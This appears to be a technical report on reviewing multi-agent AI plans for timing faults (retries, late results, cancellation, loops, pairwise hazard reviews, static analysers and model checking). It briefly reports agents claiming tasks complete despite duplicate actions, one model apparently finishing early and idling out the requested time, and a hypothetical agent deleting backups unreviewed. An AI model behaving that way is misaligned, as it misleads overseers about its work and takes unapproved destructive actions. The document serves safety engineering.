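A reviewer should also find out which other software retries calls. When a layer beneath the agent retried failed calls automatically, as many programming libraries do, the share of episodes with exactly the right actions fell from 72% to 50%. Attempts multiply across layers, so if a library makes up to four attempts per call and the agent calls twice, the service may receive eight requests. A reviewer can't rely on the agent's own report to catch duplicates, since agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

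### Results that arrive after the plan has moved on

A late reply can cause trouble even without a retry. In an example from *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), one subagent reports that a program's tests pass, and another subagent's clean-up then changes the code. The report was true, but it doesn't apply to the new version, and no message marks it as out of date.

The benchmark has 200 tasks in which subagents work while the main agent carries on. It controls delivery so that a chosen result arrives after the main agent has done the work it affects. In one task, an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement at $42, and the agent should ignore the offer. In another, the fields of an invoice arrive after the agent has checked its summary table, and the agent should revise the table.

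Half of the score depends on the final state, and half on whether the agent responds to the result by making the necessary changes, keeping valid work, avoiding forbidden actions and repeating the relevant checks. Nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100, with Claude Sonnet 5 scoring highest. Reference programs written for the individual events scored at least 96, so the tasks were feasible.

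The lowest averages were 8.6 for repeated messages and 12.2 for subagents that failed. An agent that ended its run before the result arrived scored zero, so the averages reflect both poor responses and runs that ended too early. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every result added only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

Zeng and colleagues also tried holding back all results until every subagent had finished. Average task success rose from 26.0% to 29.7%, and all nine agents improved. The gain is modest, but waiting for the whole batch is an easy safeguard when speed matters little.

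An agent can also move on before a result it needs has arrived. *AsyncTool* identifies this as a main cause of failure among the 19 older models it tested. The best of them completed 38% of the test's sets of two or three tasks. For each asynchronous call, a reviewer can ask what happens if the result never arrives, arrives twice, arrives after a newer result, or arrives after the agent has acted without it.

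### Cancelled work that keeps running

When a user cancels a task, the agent may stop while its subagents and calls continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The user cancels the task, the software confirms the cancellation, and the local program exits. But the message is still in the queue, so a remote worker can pick it up and act on the reservation.

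Most cancellation is cooperative, so the running program has to check for the request and stop itself. *Nexus* (2026) shows this with a twelve-stage task that writes one record per stage. The researchers requested cancellation after the third record. Programs that checked for cancellation before each write stopped there, but those that did not check wrote all twelve, and the system still listed their tasks as cancelled.

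Whether a call stops can depend on details that are not in the plan. According to *Airlock* (2026), OpenAI's Agents SDK stops an asynchronous tool at the next point where it pauses, but not a tool that runs without pausing. In A2A, a standard for communication between agents, the software attempts a cancellation but does not guarantee it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that the same tool stopped cleanly in one Python set-up but still took effect when it ran on a separate thread or under Node, a system for running JavaScript.

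*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes how a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's calls, can pass on a cancellation. A user can cancel a turn, a single call or a background subagent. The runtime then sends a cancellation signal to every tool that supports one, and records whether each call finished, failed or stopped. It also records which session started each subagent, so that leftover subagents can be traced. The model receives a message that the call was cancelled and that it should not attempt the same thing by other means. The paper does not measure how well this works, and the signal does not reach tools that don't support it.

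Each outside service can close that gap by refusing requests from the cancelled task. In a small set of tests by Zhu and Wang, a scheduled action went through in both runs where the task was only cancelled, and in neither of the two where it was also blocked at the service.

Even a successful cancellation leaves earlier changes in place. *Richard* (2026) is a voice assistant that deliberately lets background tasks continue after a conversation ends. If the user cancels a task, it does not undo the external writes that task has already made. Later steps may also be waiting for the cancelled task's result. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), these steps receive a placeholder marked as cancelled and may go ahead, so the coordinating agent has to remove the placeholder before it reaches the final answer.

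Cancellation can also come too early. In one run by Zeng and colleagues, the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent still held a required set of plans. The shutdown cancelled the subagent before it could deliver them, and the task failed. A reviewer should therefore check what would stop each background task and what still depends on it.

### Work that cannot finish within its own time limit

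The Amazon outage of October 2025 began with the deletion of a live DNS plan, and its second stage shows how time limits can prevent recovery. A manager program at AWS looks after the physical servers on which customers rent computing capacity. The program holds a lease on each server, which expires unless the program completes a check every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage, and leases gradually expired. Servers without a lease kept running but could not accept new work.

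DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., and the manager began to renew the leases. It had so many servers to handle that the attempts timed out before finishing. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, and the manager stopped making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected manager machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

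For example, suppose a manager handles ten requests a second and each request expires after 60 seconds. If 3,000 arrive at once, the first 600 finish in time. The other 2,400 expire, and their senders each add a new request to the back of the queue. If the manager works through the expired requests first, the new ones wait 240 seconds and expire too.

A team that applied TOO LONG to the renewal of one lease would probably find nothing wrong, because a single renewal fits easily within its time limit. To find the fault, the team must also apply MORE to the number of simultaneous renewals and ask what the system does after a long interruption. The same questions apply to a plan in which many subagents retry calls to a slow service. Raising the time limit may help, but the plan also needs to limit new attempts and discard expired ones.

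### Loops without an exit

A loop that checks for a result or asks another agent for corrections needs a condition that will eventually end it. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a run that reportedly cost $47,000. In the paper's version, an analysing agent always passes its work to a verifying agent, which always sends it back.

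The mechanism in this story is plausible, but the $47,000 figure is anecdotal. Chen and colleagues cite Anhaia's blog post *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, which credits a Medium article that the site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. ZenML's summary of the case, *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, attributes it to GetOnStack, the company that ran the agents. In that summary, the cost started at $127 a week and reached $47,000 over four weeks, and the loop ran unnoticed for 11 days, whereas Chen and colleagues describe a single run. The retellings appear to rest on the account of GetOnStack itself, which is now developing a platform for running such systems.

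A limit can also exist in the code and never take effect. The faults that Chen and colleagues found in public projects include a cap on a subagent's failures that could never trigger, because the counter reset to zero each time the software set the subagent up again. The project's maintainers have since fixed it. A reviewer should check where each counter resets, and set a separate limit on total time or spending.

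### Whether models keep track of time

Time limits and waits are easier to plan if an agent knows how long things take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents know this in October 2026, using 222 tasks and asking agents to work for set times ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. It also asked them to forecast how long tasks would take, and to estimate afterwards how long 23 of the tasks had taken. In the table, a typical error of 2 means the time was half or double what it should have been.

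| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following the request | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Typical error in forecasting | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Typical error in looking back, without time cues | 2.6 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, so it ran over when the requested time was short and stopped early when it was long. Astra kept to the requested time far better, but in 14 of 158 runs with a readable record, it appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up. Most forecasts were too long, whereas people usually underestimate how long a task will take.

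Looking back was much easier when the record contained timestamps. Sol's typical error was then only 1.07, which suggests that agents read the time from their records and have little sense of it otherwise. But an agent may not act on the timestamps it has. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether agents consider elapsed time when deciding whether to call a tool again, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report that the agents still failed when they had timestamps.

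Durations can also change while a plan is running, so a forecast that was accurate at the start can be wrong by the time the plan relies on it. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) introduces a test in which events change step lengths, constraints or available resources partway through the plan.

If a plan contains a step such as "wait ten minutes for the export, then send the file", the reviewer should change it to wait for a signal that the export has finished. The plan still needs a time limit in case the signal never comes. The team should base that limit on measured run times, not the model's forecast, and have the surrounding software enforce it.

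## A worked review of a plan with three parallel agents

The following plan is a constructed example, small enough for a reader to check every possible order. A company wants to delete accounts that nobody has used for twelve months. Before it deletes an account, it wants a verified backup, and it wants the owner to have had 30 days' notice. A main agent divides the job among three subagents and starts them all at once:

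| Agent | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1: back up the database | A2: verify the backup |
| B | B1: list the inactive accounts | B2: delete the accounts on its list |
| C | C1: list the inactive accounts | C2: email their owners 30 days' notice |

Each subagent has sensible instructions, but none of them has to wait for another.

### The step-by-step review

A team first reviews each agent's steps separately. It uses the basic guide words, the four time words and "LATE since the check". Its most useful entries might be these:

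| Step | Guide word | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| A1: back up | MORE, applied to duration | The backup takes three hours instead of one, and A2 checks an incomplete file |
| A2: verify | NO | A skips the check, and nobody notices a damaged backup |
| B1: list | MORE | B uses the wrong cut-off date and lists accounts that people still use |
| B2: delete | AS WELL AS | B also deletes files that an account shares with active users |
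| B2: delete | LATE, since B1 | An owner has logged in since B made its list, and B deletes an active account |
| C1: list | PART OF | The list leaves out accounts without an email address |
| C2: email | LATE | Owners hear about the deletion later than planned |

Most of these entries would improve the plan, but none covers the worst outcome, in which B deletes the accounts before A has copied them and before C has warned anyone. B's own steps are in the right order, since it lists the accounts before deleting them. The late email looks harmless in C's plan because no step follows it, but the delay means B could delete the accounts without warning.

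With only six steps, an alert reviewer would probably ask what the 30 days' notice is for and spot the problem anyway. That is harder with thirty steps in plans written by several agents. Gradient Institute's guidance (2025) warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Primatech's *Hazard Analysis Using Simultaneous Operation (SIMOP) Review* says that ordinary hazard studies in the process industries usually don't consider how jobs interfere with each other, and that the question is hard to fit into a regular HAZOP, so it recommends a separate review.

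### From twelve pairs to five

For the separate review, the team marks what each step reads and writes. The team also needs a column for what each step should depend on, even if the plan doesn't have the step read it.

| Step | Reads | Writes | Should also depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: back up | All accounts | The backup | |
| A2: verify | The backup | The result of the check | |
| B1: list | Accounts and login dates | Nothing shared | Logins prompted by the notice |
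| B2: delete | B's own list | The accounts | A verified backup and 30 days' notice |
| C1: list | Accounts, login dates and email addresses | Nothing shared | |
| C2: email | C's own list | The owners' inboxes | |

Each pair of agents has four pairs of steps, so there are twelve in all:

| | B1: list | B2: delete | C1: list | C2: email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: back up | Both only read accounts | Conflict over accounts | Both only read accounts | Nothing shared |
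| A2: verify | Nothing shared | Order matters | Nothing shared | Nothing shared |
| B1: list | | | Both only read accounts | Order matters |
| B2: delete | | | Conflict over accounts | Order matters |

By the strict database definition, only two pairs conflict: the backup and the deletion, and C's list and the deletion. A team that examined only those two would miss the pair that matters most to the owners, the email notice and the deletion. The email and the deletion touch different things, so either order can leave the same accounts deleted and the same emails sent, but the order affects whether the owners have a chance to react. The extra column adds this pair and two others, making five pairs to examine.

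A conflict-serializability test would not help here. B has one conflict with A and one with C, and A and C don't conflict with each other, so the precedence graph can't contain a cycle. Every possible order passes, including the one in which B deletes everything first.

### The pairwise worksheet

BEFORE and AFTER treat each step as a single moment, but a backup may last an hour, and another step can fall in the middle of it. So before the study begins, the team adds the word MEANWHILE, which means that one step happens while another is still under way. Such overlaps are common. If each of the six steps has a separate start and end, there are 34,650 possible orders of starts and ends, and only 90 of them have no overlap.

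For each of the five pairs, the team now asks six questions:

- What if one step comes BEFORE the other?
- What if it comes AFTER?
- What if it follows too EARLY, by the clock?
- What if it follows too LATE?
- What if either step takes TOO LONG?
- What if one happens MEANWHILE?

That makes 30 questions, many of which have no interesting answer. These are the main rows:

| Step | Guide word | Other step | What happens | Change to the plan |
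|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2: delete | BEFORE | A1: back up | The backup doesn't contain the deleted accounts, and nobody can restore them from it | Delete only after the backup |
| B2: delete | MEANWHILE | A1: back up | The backup may contain some of the deleted accounts but not others | Wait for a signal that the backup is complete |
| A1: back up | TOO LONG | B2: delete | B waits an hour, as scheduled, but the backup takes three | Wait for the signal, not the clock |
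| B2: delete | BEFORE | A2: verify | A finds that the backup is damaged, but the accounts are already gone | Delete only after a successful check |
| C1: list | AFTER | B2: delete | C finds no inactive accounts, emails nobody and reports success | Delete only after the notice |
| B2: delete | BEFORE | C2: email | Owners get 30 days' notice of a deletion that has already happened | Delete only after the notice |
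| B2: delete | EARLY | C2: email | B deletes the accounts ten days after the notice | Record when each email went out and enforce the 30 days |
| B2: delete | LATE | C2: email | B deletes the accounts a year later, when the owners have forgotten the email | Send a new notice after 60 days |
| C2: email | TOO LONG | B2: delete | The mail service spreads the emails over five days, so the last owners get only 25 days | Count the 30 days from each owner's own email |
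| B1: list | BEFORE | C2: email | Owners who log in because of the notice are still on B's list | Choose the accounts after the 30 days |

The original plan has no safeguard against any of these, so the usual worksheet column for existing safeguards would be empty. The row in which C finds nothing to do deserves particular attention because someone reading C's log would see a successful search with no errors and might conclude that the company had no inactive accounts.

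Under MEANWHILE, the team should also find out whether the database can back up a consistent snapshot, as some can. If it can, a deletion partway through the backup does not affect the copy, and the team should record the snapshot as a safeguard.

### How many orders are safe

Three agents with two steps each allow 90 interleavings if each step happens at a single moment. The worksheet's conditions on order rule out most of them:

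| Condition | Orders that meet it |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| The deletion comes after the verification | 45 |
| The deletion comes after the notice | 45 |
| The deletion comes after both, and is therefore last | 30 |
| The deletion is last, and B makes its list after the notice | 10 |

The figure of 30 comes from placing the deletion last. The other five steps can then fall in 5!/(2! × 2!) = 30 orders, because A's two steps and C's two steps each stay in sequence. If B's list must also follow the notice, C1, C2 and B1 form a fixed sequence of three, which can mix with A's two steps in 5!/(3! × 2!) = 10 ways.

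A team that reviewed only A and B together would stop at 45 orders. In 15 of those, B deletes the accounts before C has emailed the owners.

In this plan, the bad orderings are the most likely. If all three agents start together, and the backup takes an hour while the lists take seconds, B will almost always delete the accounts before A has verified anything.

Even the ten best orders fail as the plan stands. Nothing makes B wait 30 days, so the deletion could follow the notice by a few seconds. An owner could also log in after B makes its list and still lose the account. The ordinary review had already found that fault. Fixing the order of the agents' steps doesn't remove it, because the login isn't one of those steps.

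Making B wait 30 days before it builds its list exposes another fault, because more accounts pass the twelve-month mark during the wait. If three do so each day, B's list will contain about 90 accounts whose owners never got an email. The team had dropped the pair of B's list and C's list because both steps only read, but the passage of time changes what they find.

The wait affects the backup too. If A makes the backup on the first day, it will be a month old when B deletes the accounts, and a company that keeps backups for two weeks will no longer have it.

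### The plan after the review

The team can fix all of this with the same three agents:

1. C lists the accounts that nobody has used for twelve months and saves the list where the other agents can read it.
2. C emails each owner, and records when each email went out and whether it bounced.
3. Thirty days after the last email, A backs up the database and waits for the signal that the backup is complete.
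4. A verifies that the backup contains every account on C's list, and records the result.
5. B takes the accounts from C's list instead of making its own, and leaves out those whose emails bounced. It can do this at any time after the 30 days.
6. After A's check has succeeded, B goes through the accounts one at a time. It deletes an account only if nobody has used it for twelve months as of that moment, the notice is between 30 and 60 days old, and the verified backup is less than a day old. It skips any other account and reports it.

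The only thing that can still vary is whether B reads C's list before, between or after A's two steps, and all three of the remaining orders are safe.

The last step tests inactivity again because an owner may log in at any time. The database should test and delete each account in one atomic operation, so that no login can occur in between. If only a login can change an account's contents, the test also ensures that each deleted account matches the copy A made, so the company can restore it exactly as it was.

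The plan needs both the order constraints and the second test. Without the order constraints, B could delete an inactive account whose owner had not been notified, and without the second test, it could delete an account whose owner had responded to the notice.

Because deleting accounts is hard to reverse, it is better to build these conditions into the deletion tool, which would then refuse any request that does not meet them, than to write them into B's instructions. According to CCPS guidance on simultaneous jobs, extra administrative controls, such as rules and procedures, are often insufficient, and most cases need engineering controls as well. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for software agents and proposes that something independent of the agent intercept each tool call and check it against the rules.

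### What the pairwise review can miss

The team can find only the conflicts that show up in its table of reads and writes. Suppose the email tool looks up each address when it sends the message, but its description doesn't mention this. Then C2 also reads the accounts, and if B has already deleted them, the tool finds no addresses and sends nothing. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing and calling them. Doshi and colleagues point out that MCP has only a few optional labels for what a tool does, and that its guidance is that software should treat tools as untrusted. They propose mandatory labels for whether a tool reads, writes or both, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. These would help most with a company's own tools, since an outside supplier's labels could be wrong.

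Someone describing a single job would not think to list some of the things it shares with other jobs. In November 2020, one crew was tightening bolts on a heat exchanger at a Wacker Polysilicon plant in Tennessee while another did insulation work on the same fifth-floor platform. According to CCPS, a worker overtightened the bolts, and the equipment cracked and released hydrogen chloride gas. The bolt crew wore protective clothing in case of such a leak, but the insulation crew did not. The platform had only one staircase, and the gas cloud cut the workers off from it. Three of the insulation crew tried to climb down the pipes and fell, and one died. A list of each crew's tools and materials would not have included the staircase. Software agents might similarly share a request limit or disk space.

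Agents also add steps while they run. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a common design in which a language model looks at the results after each step and may replace the whole plan. It recommends this design because a fixed plan fails as soon as a tool returns something unexpected. In the example, agent A might find the disk full and delete old backups to make room. Nobody reviewed that step, and it forms four new pairs with the steps of B and C.

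Checking the plan at a different time does not fully solve this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents' behaviour, says that a check before execution needs the complete plan, while a check during execution can't cover actions the agent has not yet generated. *Osprey* (2025) presents an agent system for particle accelerators that generates its whole plan before it calls any tool. Operators can see which earlier results each step uses, and can approve, edit or reject each step. This suits a timing review well, although the links between steps don't show what else a tool may read or change. Where agents must be free to replan, a team could make an agent pause whenever its new step would change shared state, and review that step against the other agents' remaining steps.

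People and programs outside the plan cause similar problems. Over 30 days, support staff may merge accounts, and a scheduled job may remove old backups. Each such action adds six pairs to check, one with each step in the plan. Offshore operators use lists of questions to find outside actions like these. The keyword list in Working Together for Safety's *Simultaneous Operations* (2021), a Norwegian recommendation, includes questions about maintenance in neighbouring areas and simultaneous construction projects. It also tells reviewers to consider what happens if the schedule changes.

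Checking pairs can also miss faults that need three participants, such as the one with the newly inactive accounts, which needed C's list, the passage of time and B's list. Working Together for Safety has a partial answer for oil and gas platforms. Its matrix treats production as always running. The reader finds a second activity that may run alongside production, then reads across to see whether a third may join them. For example, during production and drilling in a well that isn't yet in a safe condition, crews may lower tools on a cable into a secured well, but may not do the most hazardous class of work with flames or sparks. This works because one of the three activities never changes. If 20 agents can all vary, there are 1,140 groups of three to check.

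The recommendation also requires two independent barriers for each activity, so that one failure cannot cause an accident. This gives some protection against combinations that nobody listed. In the revised plan, the verified backup provides this protection, because the company can still restore an account if the notice or the second test goes wrong.

### What the review costs

At three minutes each, the 30 questions in the example would take an hour and a half, which fits into one meeting. The ordinary review would probably take longer. Primatech estimates two hours for a small, simple part of a chemical process and four to six hours or more for a complex one. By its definition, a part can be a step in a procedure, so the six steps would take twelve hours at two hours each, although a step such as "list the inactive accounts" should need far less time than a section of a plant. Rausand advises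 against sessions longer than two hours and lists the time a study takes among the common objections to the method.

Larger plans soon become impractical to review by hand. Twenty agents with five steps each form 4,750 cross-agent pairs. Reviewing each pair for a minute would take 79 hours, while the agents might finish the work in less than an hour. The table of reads and writes removes most pairs before the meeting, but somebody has to make it. It therefore makes sense to save the full worksheet for plans that will run many times or include actions that nobody can undo.

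*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting how much each reviewer handles in a given period. If the queue exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It should leave low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. In the example, the two lists could go ahead without review, and the team could concentrate on the deletion.

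### Evidence on guide words for AI systems

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of timing guide words on the plans of parallel AI agents. The nearest evidence concerns single actions, or human-machine teams that don't use language models.

The closest match to the wording itself is *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025), which uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This method starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them. A checklist covers what happens if each action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The paper applies the method to one example, a chatbot that recommends walking trails, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to suggest the entries.

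The model helped them list 145 possible losses for 20 groups of people, as well as 1,159 hazards. Going through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. With a person supervising, they then merged the hazards into 50. They applied the timing checklist to a single action, in which data scientists change the chatbot's model or instructions. The checklist led them to consider an upgrade made too soon, without proper analysis, and one made too late. They also noticed that their monitoring design did not ensure that anyone would look at the dashboard.

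The example shows that a language model can fill in such a checklist quickly. It doesn't show how many real faults the checklist catches, because the study had no known faults to find and no comparison group working without the checklist. Hong and colleagues also found that the analysis soon became unmanageable as they widened it, and they warn against leaving the judgement to the model. A team using a model for the 30 questions above would likewise have to read and weigh the answers.

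Doshi and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, turned the results of an STPA into rules that software can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. One rule requires the agent to email every attendee once, immediately after each change to an event. They described the agent, its tools and a set of rules in a modelling language called Alloy, then used software to search all runs up to a certain length. The search quickly found runs that leaked private information when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included. The result is preliminary because they had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent. This email rule also covers only one agent's calls. If a second agent moved the event between the change and the email, the first agent would obey the rule and still send the wrong time.

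*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Like Hong and colleagues' checklist, its method covers actions stopped too soon or applied for too long, and it examines one action at a time.

In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, written for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, Chambers (2025) proposes other new guide words for AI, such as MISINTERPRETATION, OVERCONFIDENCE and DRIFT. He tries them in a worksheet on a self-driving factory vehicle that has to avoid people and similar vehicles. None of the five words in the published part of the worksheet concerns timing or the order of steps, although one row gives deadlock as a possible consequence. The worksheet is conceptual, so it doesn't measure whether the new words find more hazards than the old ones.

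The best evidence for reviewing combinations comes from aviation. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) extends STPA to look for unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers, whether people or machines. The method examines gaps, overlaps and handovers in responsibility, and an algorithm groups similar combinations to keep their number manageable. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, it found causes of accidents that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This supports the idea behind the pairwise worksheet. But a second analysis of any system may find something new, whatever the method, and the case study does not separate that effect from the method's own. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies another extension of STPA to missions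 with several drones, where observers had seen poor communication and confusion over roles.

A direct trial would not be hard to run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests testing human reviewers by planting known errors in the work sent to them for approval and counting how many they catch. Researchers could plant timing faults in agent plans, give some teams the ordinary worksheet and others the pairwise one, and compare how many faults each group finds per hour.

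## Software that searches plans for timing faults

A team reviewing twenty agents by hand would have to check 4,750 pairs of steps. Software can search far faster, but only if the team can supply the input it needs. The four approaches below differ greatly in the input they require.

| Approach | What it works from | What it does | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching call pairs | Descriptions of the tools | Watches an agent's calls for risky pairs | A halted call and an alert |
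| Static analysis | A workflow fixed in advance | Compares the workflow with known fault patterns, without running it | The step or shared field at fault |
| Model checking | A small mathematical model and a condition it must meet | Follows every possible order of events | A sequence of events that breaks the condition, if there is one |
| Randomised scheduling | A program that can run many times | Runs it in deliberately varied orders | A run that fails |

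### Matching pairs of calls

Lilienthal and Hong built a tool called State Integrity Monitoring to find check-to-use gaps. It lists every ordered pair of tools in an environment and uses GPT-4o to judge, from the tool descriptions alone, whether the first call could be a check that the second relies on. While the agent works, the monitor follows its calls and proposed plans. If the next call would complete a risky pair, the monitor halts it and alerts the user.

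The researchers tested the monitor on TOCTOU-Bench, their set of 66 everyday tasks. It found 25% of the faults they had labelled by hand in the reference sequences (14 of 56) and 14% of those in the plans GPT-4o generated (about 8 of 55).

The monitor's reported AUC scores were 0.62 and 0.57, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For a yes-or-no detector, AUC is the average of the share of faults it finds and the share of safe cases it leaves alone. If the monitor gives only yes-or-no answers, these scores mean that it raised almost no false alarms, though it was tested on only ten or eleven safe sequences.

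Lilienthal and Hong attribute the missed faults to a lack of context, because the people who labelled the tasks could also see the user's request and the agent's plan. Suppose an agent reads a calendar and then creates an event. The second call depends on the first if the user asked for a meeting on Tuesday at ten "if I'm free", but not if the user asked for a list of today's meetings and a reminder to buy milk. The calls are the same in both cases, so a label based on the tool descriptions must be wrong for one of them. The monitor also follows one agent's calls and does not consider who else could change the calendar.

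GPT-4o is an old model, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with a newer one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, found only two papers on check-to-use faults in agents: the GPT-4o study and the study of browser agents by Jiang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues are still calling for benchmarks that test whether agents can anticipate and detect conflicts with each other.

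Indirect evidence suggests that newer models would do better with more context. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) cites a finding by Jain and Purandare that leading models reliably detect race conditions and deadlocks in small programs when they can see all the code. The agent in the database study had a harder job because it had to choose what to read from about 406,000 lines of code, and only the running system held a record of the order of events. The agent's wrong explanations were consistent with the evidence it could see.

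### Static analysis of fixed workflows

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published APSIS, a static analyser that examines agent workflows without running them. It works on applications in which a developer has fixed the steps and their connections in advance, as in LangGraph. APSIS reads the graph formed by these steps and connections, along with details the connections don't show, such as whether a shared field has a reducer to combine parallel changes. It then checks for twelve fault patterns.

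APSIS treats two steps as concurrent if no path through the graph leads from either one to the other. This is close to Lamport's definition, and it lets the software do part of the pairwise review automatically. These patterns concern timing and order:

- **Racing write.** Two concurrent steps write to the same field, and the field has no reducer.
- **Stale read.** One step reads a store and another writes to it, but no path leads from the write to the read.
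- **Early join.** Two parallel branches of different lengths lead to the same step, and nothing makes that step wait for both. It can then run twice.
- **Mis-ordered confirmation.** The workflow asks a person for approval before any agent has produced something to approve, or asks for two approvals in a row with no decision between them about whether the second is necessary.

Taken literally, the definition of concurrent steps also covers two alternative branches. This can cause false alarms, because only one of the branches will run. The stale-read pattern, by contrast, can miss real faults. If the write comes first, APSIS accepts the plan, although a colleague or another program could change the value again before the agent uses it.

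To find out which faults occur in practice, Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from 13 frameworks. They kept the 783 in which the fault came from the workflow's own logic and the repair visibly changed the graph. Because of this selection, the collection is useful for building an analyser but can't show how many faults such an analyser would miss. Many of the 783 faults are unrelated to timing, such as a connection to a misspelt step name. About three quarters of the 783 can't be found from the connections alone.

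The researchers then tested APSIS on 135 faulty workflows from this collection and on the repaired version of each. They compared it with the frameworks' own checks, the general code analyser CodeQL, and three language models given a description of the fault categories.

| Method | Faulty workflows flagged | Repaired workflows flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
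| CodeQL, extended to read workflow graphs | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88% | 67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The language models found about as many faults as APSIS, but they also reported faults in at least half of the repaired workflows. When the researchers required the right category of fault as well, the models' success rate fell to between 39% and 44%. Seeing the whole workflow is not enough, probably in part because many of these faults depend on a framework's rules for running steps and merging changes, which the workflow's code doesn't state. APSIS has those rules built in.

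Of the workflows that APSIS flagged, 91% were faulty. This figure, known as precision, would be lower if fewer than half of the test workflows had been faulty. If a company had 1,000 workflows and 50 were faulty, APSIS would flag 42 of the faulty ones and 76 of the sound ones, assuming the same detection and false-alarm rates. Only about a third of its warnings would be right. The list would still be manageable, because each warning names a particular step or field. APSIS takes 0.7 seconds to check a typical workflow.

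The patterns and the test cases came from the same collection of reports, so the results may overstate how well APSIS works. Better evidence comes from more than 40 public projects outside the collection, where APSIS found 36 previously unknown faults. The maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One was in an example workflow from the chip company NVIDIA that splits a batch of documents among parallel steps. Each step writes its summary to the same field, which had no reducer. The example worked on small batches, but on larger ones it could lose a summary or stop with an error.

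Other analysers look for narrower problems. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test of whether human approval always comes before a dangerous call. The software removes every approval step from the graph and looks for a path from the start to the dangerous tool. If one remains, the agent can reach the tool without approval. For the guide word TOO LONG, *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a search for loops that can repeat costly or state-changing actions without an effective limit.

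### Plans that the agent makes up as it goes

All of these analysers need a graph before the agents start. If an agent can add steps while it runs, the software has to check the new graph too. An agent that improvises every step has no graph to check, and its instructions are a poor substitute. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents read widely and that nobody can predict exactly what they will read.

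One compromise is to make the agent write its whole plan before it calls any tool. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on an agent design from Google DeepMind in which a language model writes this plan as a short program. The CaMeLoT software turns the program into a diagram of states and checks it against rules about the order of actions. For example, an agent that responds to security alerts may have to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the plan breaks a rule, the software sends a description of that path to the language model, which tries to repair the plan.

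This software can catch BEFORE faults in a plan written seconds earlier. To keep the diagram small, it assumes that a loop can end after any number of repetitions, so it may reject some safe plans. It also checks one program at a time, so a second agent's step between the approval and the disconnection would not appear in the diagram.

### Model checking

Model checking can cover several agents at once. The team describes the plan in a language such as TLA+, which Lamport created for systems in which several things happen at the same time. The description states how things stand at the start, which steps each agent can take next, and a condition that must always hold. A program called TLC then does the following:

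1. It takes the starting state and works out every state that one step by any agent could lead to.
2. It checks the condition in each new state.
3. It repeats this from every new state until there are none left.
4. If a state breaks the condition, it prints the steps that led there, which are known as a counterexample.

TLC covers every order of events without listing them all, because many orders pass through the same state. Suppose the state records only how many steps each agent has completed. Two agents with five steps each have 252 possible orders but 6 × 6 = 36 states, since each agent has completed between zero and five steps. Three such agents have 756,756 orders and 216 states. A useful model also records data, which adds many more states, but TLC still examines each state only once.

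Khan used TLC to produce counterexamples for four of the five anomalies, all except the split view. None needed more than two agents, and the one for stale generation needed only one shared entry. Khan also used TLC to test a proposed remedy for stale generation, taking a consistent snapshot at the moment of reading, and TLC found a counterexample after 1,934 states.

A fault found with two agents also exists in a larger system, because the extra agents could do nothing. But finding no fault with two agents doesn't rule one out in a larger system, since a third agent might make a new fault possible. Checking the larger system soon becomes slow. For one model with two agents, a single shared entry and three operations, TLC searched all 9.3 million states in 38 seconds. With three agents and six operations, it had searched more than 150 million states after ten minutes and still hadn't finished.

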